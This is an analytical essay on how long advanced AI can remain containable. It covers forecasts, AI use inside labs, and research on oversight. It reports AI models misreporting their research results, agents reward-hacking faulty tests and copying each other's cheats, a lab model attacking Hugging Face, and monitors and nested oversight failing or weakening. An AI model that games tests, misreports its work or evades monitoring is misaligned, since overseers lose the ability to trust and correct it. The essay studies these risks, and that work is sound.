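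In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, when the companies first described their progress, but he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this mainly on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among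 the most famous in mathematics.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking deep mathematical questions or opening new fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that measurably work and can manage without new theory. Cindy Wu objects that choosing the right measure is most of the difficulty. Patel proposes several measures that answer part of her objection, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But checking a mathematical proof takes little computation, while testing a new training method may take a large and expensive experiment, so a shortage of chips would weaken the comparison with mathematics.

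Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that better software alone, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, could sustain an intelligence explosion through many tenfold improvements. The two agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one warrants a serious plan.

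None of these dates is a forecast of when containment will fail. A superhuman AI researcher could still be below the containment limit, and a less capable system could escape from a careless company earlier. Lifland does connect the dates to containment failure, and worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

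### Lengthening the period by choice

Companies and governments could also prolong the containable period by limiting AI capabilities until safeguards catch up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down for this purpose, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) adds that the first limit would depend on whether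 developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common rules.

If every company obeyed such limits and measured both capability and containment correctly, capability would never reach the containment limit, but measuring them is difficult. Alongside other tests, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower number means better prediction, and a perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

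A limit on perplexity alone would still let companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become harder to contain while staying within the limit.

MIRI's researchers want governments to enforce a halt. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and that limit. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more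 computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually undo a limit on computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal maximum in about 15 months would match one four times as large today. Research is much harder to police than chips because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers. The agreement therefore relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

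The agreement also has to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that the agreement would give up America's lead, could leak secrets to inspectors and might help authoritarian governments. They believe it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist. They also warn that further progress in AI could make it unenforceable.

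## Does the danger wait for AI to spread through the economy?

A treaty to slow AI would be less urgent if slow adoption across the economy already gave us enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion gives some reason to hope it does, but only for harms that need wide deployment. An intelligence explosion would only require a few companies to use AI heavily in their own research, even if everyone else carried on as before.

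Two rates of adoption therefore affect how long the containable period lasts, the rate across the economy and the rate within the companies that build the most capable systems. In 2026 these rates differed greatly.

### What the adoption surveys measure

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60 percent do. These figures include any business that uses AI, whether one clerk consults a chatbot or AI agents run the warehouse.

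Gallup surveyed employees instead. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, so only about three in ten of those who use AI at work use it every day. Gallup's 53 percent is about twice the Census figure, but the two are compatible because a large firm counts once in a survey of businesses and thousands of times in a survey of employees, and because some employees use AI that their firm hasn't adopted.

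In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that was flat. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since factory owners also had electricity long before they gained much from it. But profit is a poor guide to danger, because a firm may let an agent read all its email and earn nothing from it.

Firms that have already adopted AI are using stronger models more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that from April 20 to November 22, its business customers' weekly requests per active user to large reasoning models, which suit harder and longer problems, grew 3.5-fold, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Use tended to grow faster in departments where a new model improved more on a test of office tasks, but the correlation was only 0.34, so better models don't automatically get more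 use.

None of these figures measures how often people let AI make decisions. At one company, one employee might have an AI subscription and never open it, a second might ask a chatbot to reword emails 20 times a day, and a third might let an agent approve refunds overnight. A survey about access would count all three, and a survey about frequent use would count the last two. Only the third has given an AI system the power to act, which matters most for containment. The surveys are good evidence that most of the economy is adopting AI gradually, but they could miss a rapid increase in delegated power among firms that already use it.

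### AI at work inside the AI companies

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than the employees Gallup surveyed. OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at list prices, in mid-August. At that time, its agents were already running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth were using at least $23,000 each. Emberson describes the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

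Spending and running time measure effort, and an agent that makes no progress still adds to both. The success rates in OpenAI's November report are more informative. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Some of the rise may reflect changes in the tasks that researchers choose to delegate, as the Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For its September figures, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases where the outcome was unclear, which adds to the uncertainty in the rates.

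A success rate does not translate directly into faster research, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a researcher gives every task to an agent, checks the result, and redoes the failures by hand. Let s be the share of tasks that the agent completes, and c the time needed to check each one, as a fraction of the time it would take by hand. The researcher's output then rises by a factor of:

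1 / (1 − s + c)

If checking takes a fifth of the time, March's success rate of 23 percent would have made the researcher only 3 percent more productive, while October's 46 percent would make them 35 percent more productive. Steady improvement in agents can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly seem important. The gains also differ greatly by kind of work. In the table, the success rates for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's summary. The last column is illustrative and uses the same made-up checking time.

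| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed unaided | Researcher's output, if checking takes a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.4 times |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.1 times |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 times |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% | 1.1 times |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.05 times |

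Naam reads the companies' data more sceptically, finding that agents can achieve an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths more than 30 times greater. An 80 percent standard makes sense for work that nobody will check, but where checking is quick, a researcher can benefit from an agent that fails half the time.

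People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers (who handle the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

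METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled rests partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed very roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

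Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that Garicano and Imas think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Growth in training compute did not speed up, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version of a similar index shows its best models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 percent higher, far short of a doubling, although the two periods overlap, which partly hides any change.

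Outsiders also see these gains late. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express reported that three of these models finished training between July and October. Outside businesses could not yet have adopted them, so no survey of the economy could have detected whatever they added to Anthropic's research.

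### Research with nobody in charge

AI that helps people do research faster is still a long way from AI that does research by itself. Two experiments in 2026 tested AI doing research without people.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two AI models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper about it. Each was given 3,000 hours on graphics chips, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. A generous reading would give it 35 percent, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have copied earlier work. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, effectively no improvement.

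Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs and benefiting from luck. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. This behaviour raises c in the formula above, because a researcher who can't trust an agent's reports has to check everything.

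Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore also struggled to carry out the right idea when they had it.

The test covers only one successful invention. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, and nobody knows how often a good researcher with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer would have matched the published technique. Fifteen percent of an unusually good result may therefore be closer to ordinary human performance than it sounds. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test.

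In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents more freedom. They asked agents to write papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as reviewers would. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for chips, and open access to the web.

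The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to weak experimental design, conclusions that the results didn't support, and writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had found. Automatic reviewers that the agents ran on their drafts had raised many of the same problems, but the agents mostly kept to their original approach. Neither agent spent half its money, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

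The agents had budget left over, so more money alone would not have fixed these papers. But the study covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered both in their own way, which may have made them harsher on a different approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the work, describes it as early evidence from two case studies. Opus 4.8 is also several releases old, though newer models still have trouble with ordinary work at a research organisation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

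These results are a good reason to doubt that AI research was running without people in late 2026. They are less reassuring about containment, because an agent can have dangerous access without having good research judgement. An agent that watches training runs has to connect to the systems that run them, and one that launches runs needs permission to start programs on the company's chips. The companies grant this access for the routine work that agents do best.

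The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI research model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*, so the model reached another organisation's computers without any customer having adopted it. That kind of harm did not require wide deployment, though something much worse might.

OpenAI's response also shows that restrictions inside a lab can take effect without hospitals or banks first changing their habits. The company shut down the service it used for training on July 20, then restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. But restricting one model can speed up work on others. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models further on August 7, the chips allotted to them in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent within a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

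### A military that did not wait

AI companies might be a special case because AI is their business, so armed forces are a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The US military uses Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

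One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision.

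Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether AI caused the deaths at Minab. They also can't tell from the pace of the strikes how carefully people reviewed them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 100 officers working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each. The public doesn't know how many people took part, or how much of the work they had done before the war.

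But the danger of mistakes did not keep AI out of decisions about whom to kill. The military did not rush, since the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, but it went further than the cautious hospitals and car companies in Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Those institutions are careful largely because they bear the consequences of their own errors. In a war, the people who suffer from a mistake usually can't sue, and much of the evidence is secret. Danger can even speed adoption, because a commander who waits for better software may lose soldiers in the meantime.

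Maven is weak evidence about AI systems that act against their operators, because there is no sign that it acted against its own. It is more relevant to passive loss of control. If a supplier's chief executive doesn't know what the company's model did in a disputed strike, people may be relying on AI in ways that nobody can fully reconstruct.

### Measurements that could settle the matter

A company could test how much AI speeds up its research by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams the newest agents and the other half last year's. After three months, it would compare their progress on measures chosen in advance. The teams couldn't share results until the end, or those with old agents would benefit from discoveries made with new ones.

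Asking researchers is much easier but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. OpenAI asked a more careful question: what would researchers give up to keep their agents for three months? The median answer was 40 percent of the team's staff. Valuing 60 people with agents as much as 100 people without them implies that agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. But the researchers didn't actually have to give up any staff.

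The trial would be most informative at the extremes. If teams with last year's agents kept up, the feedback loop in AI research would be weak, and the slow pace of the wider economy would be a better guide to the containable period. If they made only half as much progress, surveys of ordinary businesses would be of little use for estimating how long the period will last.

Tracking which parts of research AI has taken over would also help. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into the same broad phases, and as of August, high-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote. A sharp rise in that share would be an early sign that people were handing over the direction of research as well as the labour.

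Even a precise figure for the speed-up would leave out what agents can access. OpenAI's September report covers spending, running time, experiments and success rates, but not permissions. To assess containment, companies would need to count how many internal agents can change the software that monitors them, copy a model's weights or connect to outside computers, and measure how long each runs before a person checks its work. Ten thousand agents that can only read logs may be less dangerous than ten that can edit the monitor. Publishing exact permissions could help an attacker, but totals would reveal little about how a company trains its models, the kind of information Anthropic wanted to protect when it redacted METR's report.

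## Can oversight keep up with the systems it watches?

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but someone still has to watch what it does, and people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Inc. Russia reports these figures from a letter to the British prime minister by the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published on November 30. The AISI leaders warn that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and the errors those systems miss could affect later models.

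More capable AI systems can build better monitors, but they may also be better at evading them. People can use these systems to build monitors only as long as the systems cooperate.

### A model of the race

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this race in 2026, written mainly by David Johnston. The model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into two kinds. *Cooperative* labour makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and *uncooperative* labour makes them harder to. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. The model classifies labour by task, so an AI system that undermines oversight on 5 percent of its tasks contributes both kinds.

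Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*. For example, a well-behaved agent might write a training exercise that happens to reward hiding mistakes. The model includes no leakage from uncooperative to cooperative labour, because carelessness seldom makes a system easier to oversee.

Developers limit the damage with monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data. Let m be the stock of this detect-and-fix machinery and e the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape it. The share of misbehaviour that developers can detect, or coverage, is:

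O = m / (m + e)

People and cooperative AI add to m, while uncooperative AI adds to e by working on evasion. Even without evasion, e grows as systems become larger and more automated, because they are harder to follow. If the uncooperative share of AI rises, less labour goes into m and more into e. Coverage then falls, more misbehaviour survives into the next generation, and the uncooperative share rises again. The loop can also run in reverse, with better coverage leaving less uncooperative labour to work against it.

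EleutherAI estimates that developers currently observe misbehaviour on about 2.5 percent of tasks, based on OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT and simulated tests by Google DeepMind. It guesses that coverage is about 50 percent, which would make the true rate about 5 percent. A leakage rate of about 6 percent would account for that rate. The table applies the model's equations to 1,000 units of AI labour, at a stage when AI does nearly all the work.

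| | If 5% is uncooperative | If 25% is uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative labour that reproduces itself | 50 | 250 |
| Leakage from cooperative labour | 59 | 47 |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers detect | 47% | 34% |
| Share that they detect and fix | 26% | 19% |
| Uncooperative labour that fixes stop | 28 | 56 |
| Uncooperative labour that remains | 81 | 241 |
| Uncooperative share of the new labour | 8% | 25% |

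The uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and climbs because the new labour is less cooperative than the old. It settles near 25 percent, where new labour has the same mix as the labour that produced it. Much of the rise comes from falling coverage. If coverage stayed at 50 percent, the share would settle near 16 percent.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10 percent as high risk, though it says the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. A share of 25 percent would mean that a quarter of the work of building AI was making AI harder to control, not that AI had escaped or taken over.

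The result challenges the argument for a self-extending containable period because the model already assumes that argument's main premise. In the model, cooperative AI builds monitors, so monitoring speeds up whenever AI does, and faster progress changes only how soon the outcome arrives. The uncooperative share still ends up too high on EleutherAI's central estimates, because the ways to escape monitoring also grow with AI.

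### How far the central estimate can move

Fairly modest changes would bring the long-run share below 10 percent. It would be enough to halve the leakage rate, roughly triple monitoring effort, or make uncooperative labour reproduce itself 30 percent less effectively than cooperative labour. Fixing known problems six times as fast would also be enough, but even extremely fast fixing could not bring the share below about 8 percent, because developers can't fix problems they haven't seen. Reducing only the misbehaviour that people cause today would make no lasting difference, because AI soon does most of the work.

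In the model, slightly worse assumptions lead to full takeover by uncooperative labour. When EleutherAI ran it many times with different plausible values, the share of uncooperative labour stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of runs. Whether oversight can keep up therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

The failures are usually gradual. EleutherAI's central estimate is that AI labour doubles every five months, a rate at which it would match human labour in AI development after about a year. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after that, and takes more than five years to reach 20 percent. The runs that end above 20 percent typically reach that level sooner, about 1.4 years after AI matches human labour. A quarter of them reach it within about five months, and another quarter take more than three years.

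Developers would often get a warning. If they observe no more misbehaviour when AI labour matches human labour than they do today, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent. If they observe more, it falls to 29 percent. But a low observed rate never guarantees safety, because low coverage can hide misbehaviour. An uncooperative share of 5 percent with 50 percent coverage produces the same observed rate, 2.5 percent, as a share of 8.3 percent with 30 percent coverage.

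EleutherAI also tried to reproduce the sudden failure in *AI 2027*, using a leakage rate of 90 percent. At that rate, monitoring and fixing would both have to become about 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10 percent. But a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow one, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding and would misbehave visibly in the meantime.

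The weakest assumption is probably that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this isn't true today, but expects it to become closer to true. A chatbot can lie to a customer, for example, without making the next chatbot any more likely to lie. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, uncooperative labour would settle at about 1.5 percent. But the model also holds constant several rates that could fluctuate, and a brief period in which uncooperative traits spread easily could do lasting damage. Letting these rates fluctuate cuts the proportion of good runs from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent.

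The model also leaves out any change of policy. A company that saw misbehaviour rising might stop building new systems and spend the money on safety. Partly for this reason, EleutherAI regards the model as least reliable once the uncooperative share is large. EleutherAI's plain-language guide to the model, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, says the most important thing to understand is what will happen when misbehaviour no longer needs human help to persist.

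### When the overseer is weaker

EleutherAI's model treats coverage as one number, but coverage must depend partly on how much more capable the watched system is than its overseer. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points lower than the other's, its chance of winning is:

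1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player 200 points behind should win about 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind about 9 percent.

An AI system's general rating doesn't directly give its rating as an overseer. Engels and colleagues found that very weak systems all play a given game equally badly, that extra capability then improves their play, and that beyond some point it stops helping. They first checked this on a version of Nim, in which players take objects from piles, and then applied it to four other games: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for a flaw deliberately planted in code, and a war game.

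Engels and colleagues also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The argument for a self-extending period relies on this chain of handovers, and they worked out how many steps it should have. The table gives an invented example in which the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, but the overseer has a 400-point advantage at every step because overseeing is easier than evading.

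| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but adding steps creates more chances to fail, so about four steps are best in this example. If overseeing had no built-in advantage, extra steps would only lower the overall chance of success. A single step across a 400-point gap would succeed 9 percent of the time, while two 200-point steps would both succeed less than 6 percent of the time.

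Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general capability, nested oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate, 14 percent in Mafia, 10 percent in the search for planted flaws and 9 percent in the war game. The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

These figures suggest that large gaps are hard to bridge, but they describe single contests. If an overseer has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each harmful act, it has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of 22. Weak oversight can therefore expose a system that misbehaves often, but it offers little protection against one that waits for a single opportunity to do permanent harm.

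The debate result is the most hopeful of the four, and theorists have since tried to establish when debate can be trusted. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. But a dishonest debater may give an argument so convoluted that its opponent can't find the mistake. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of the conditions under which debate still works against such arguments.

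Work with human judges has been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping people check answers from a model that was usually right, and found no overall advantage. When participants did their own research online, they became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

### How well developers can watch current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The report also argues that pervasive hidden misalignment in a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

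METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk in July was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

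The criticism comes from a review that the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight and that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

METR's reasoning matters more than its verdict for the length of the containable period. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, that is good evidence that the gap G in the levee formula was still open in July, but not that d, the speed at which the limit rises, is close to g. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, reassurance based on limited capability has to be renewed often.

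METR soon examined a related risk, with much better access to Anthropic's private data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

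Anthropic has given METR's researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers elsewhere said they were getting far less time to study new models, just as those models became harder to measure.

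The direct evidence on monitoring is worse. Companies commonly use one AI system to review another's actions, the reasoning text it writes, or both, and to block harmful actions. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight might weaken as AI develops. AISI then tracked the properties this oversight depends on while testing new models before release. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

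AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) links this trend to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during its own tests. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The results come from tests, some deliberately artificial, so they don't show how often monitors miss something in ordinary use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Anthropic says its models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

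AISI's findings suggest that EleutherAI may be too optimistic about coverage. The central estimate assumes that developers could sustain 50 percent coverage indefinitely if nearly all AI labour were cooperative. Lowering that figure to 40 percent and changing nothing else raises the model's long-run uncooperative share from about 25 percent to about 40 percent. However, AISI did not measure coverage as EleutherAI defines it, so its results cannot be used directly in the model.

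### Cheating that spreads among agents

A company could try to compensate for weak monitors by using more of them, but extra monitors help much less if they fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one AI agent's misconduct affects others, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit its code anyway or report the fault. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated. When they saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

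Catching cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents could see the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

That experiment shows that agents' failures may be far from independent even when the agents do not share a conversation. It is not evidence that AI checkers fail together, because its reviewer did its job almost perfectly. But suppose checkers behaved as Vaid's workers did, with a 7 percent chance of failing when working alone and a 94 percent chance after seeing a colleague's accepted failure. Two independent checkers would both fail about 0.5 percent of the time. If the second could see the first one's work,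 both would fail about 6.6 percent of the time, so the second checker would add almost nothing.

Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Over four rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12 percent.

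Other results suggest that operators could contain such outbreaks. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and two after a second warning. Seeing a cheat accepted made agents much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

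The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company might therefore make its checkers more independent of one another by using models from different developers. The ranking of models may change with the task, though. In another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often an outbreak would start in practice.

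### AI as a safety researcher

If AI could do safety research as well as it does other AI research, developers might get the threefold increase in monitoring or sixfold increase in fixing that EleutherAI's model requires. The sixfold increase would be demanding, because developers would have to halve known kinds of misbehaviour about every 20 days. EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's audits that these halve about every four months as new models replace old ones.

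AI agents might help with this work. Once people have identified a failure, they can score each attempted fix, so agents can try many methods and keep the one that works best. But faster fixing alone can't bring the uncooperative share below 8 percent, because developers also need to find failures nobody has described yet and decide which lines of research to pursue.

AI seems weaker at that kind of judgement. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two AI research papers, but reviewers rejected both, partly for weak experimental design. According to Inc. Russia, the letter from AISI's leaders also lists AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself among the things that could slow progress.

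Two papers are little evidence, and AI may be better or worse at judging safety research than other research. If AI judges safety research poorly too, an AI company's agents might be able to fix a hundred known problems a month while its staff still have to work out what to look for.

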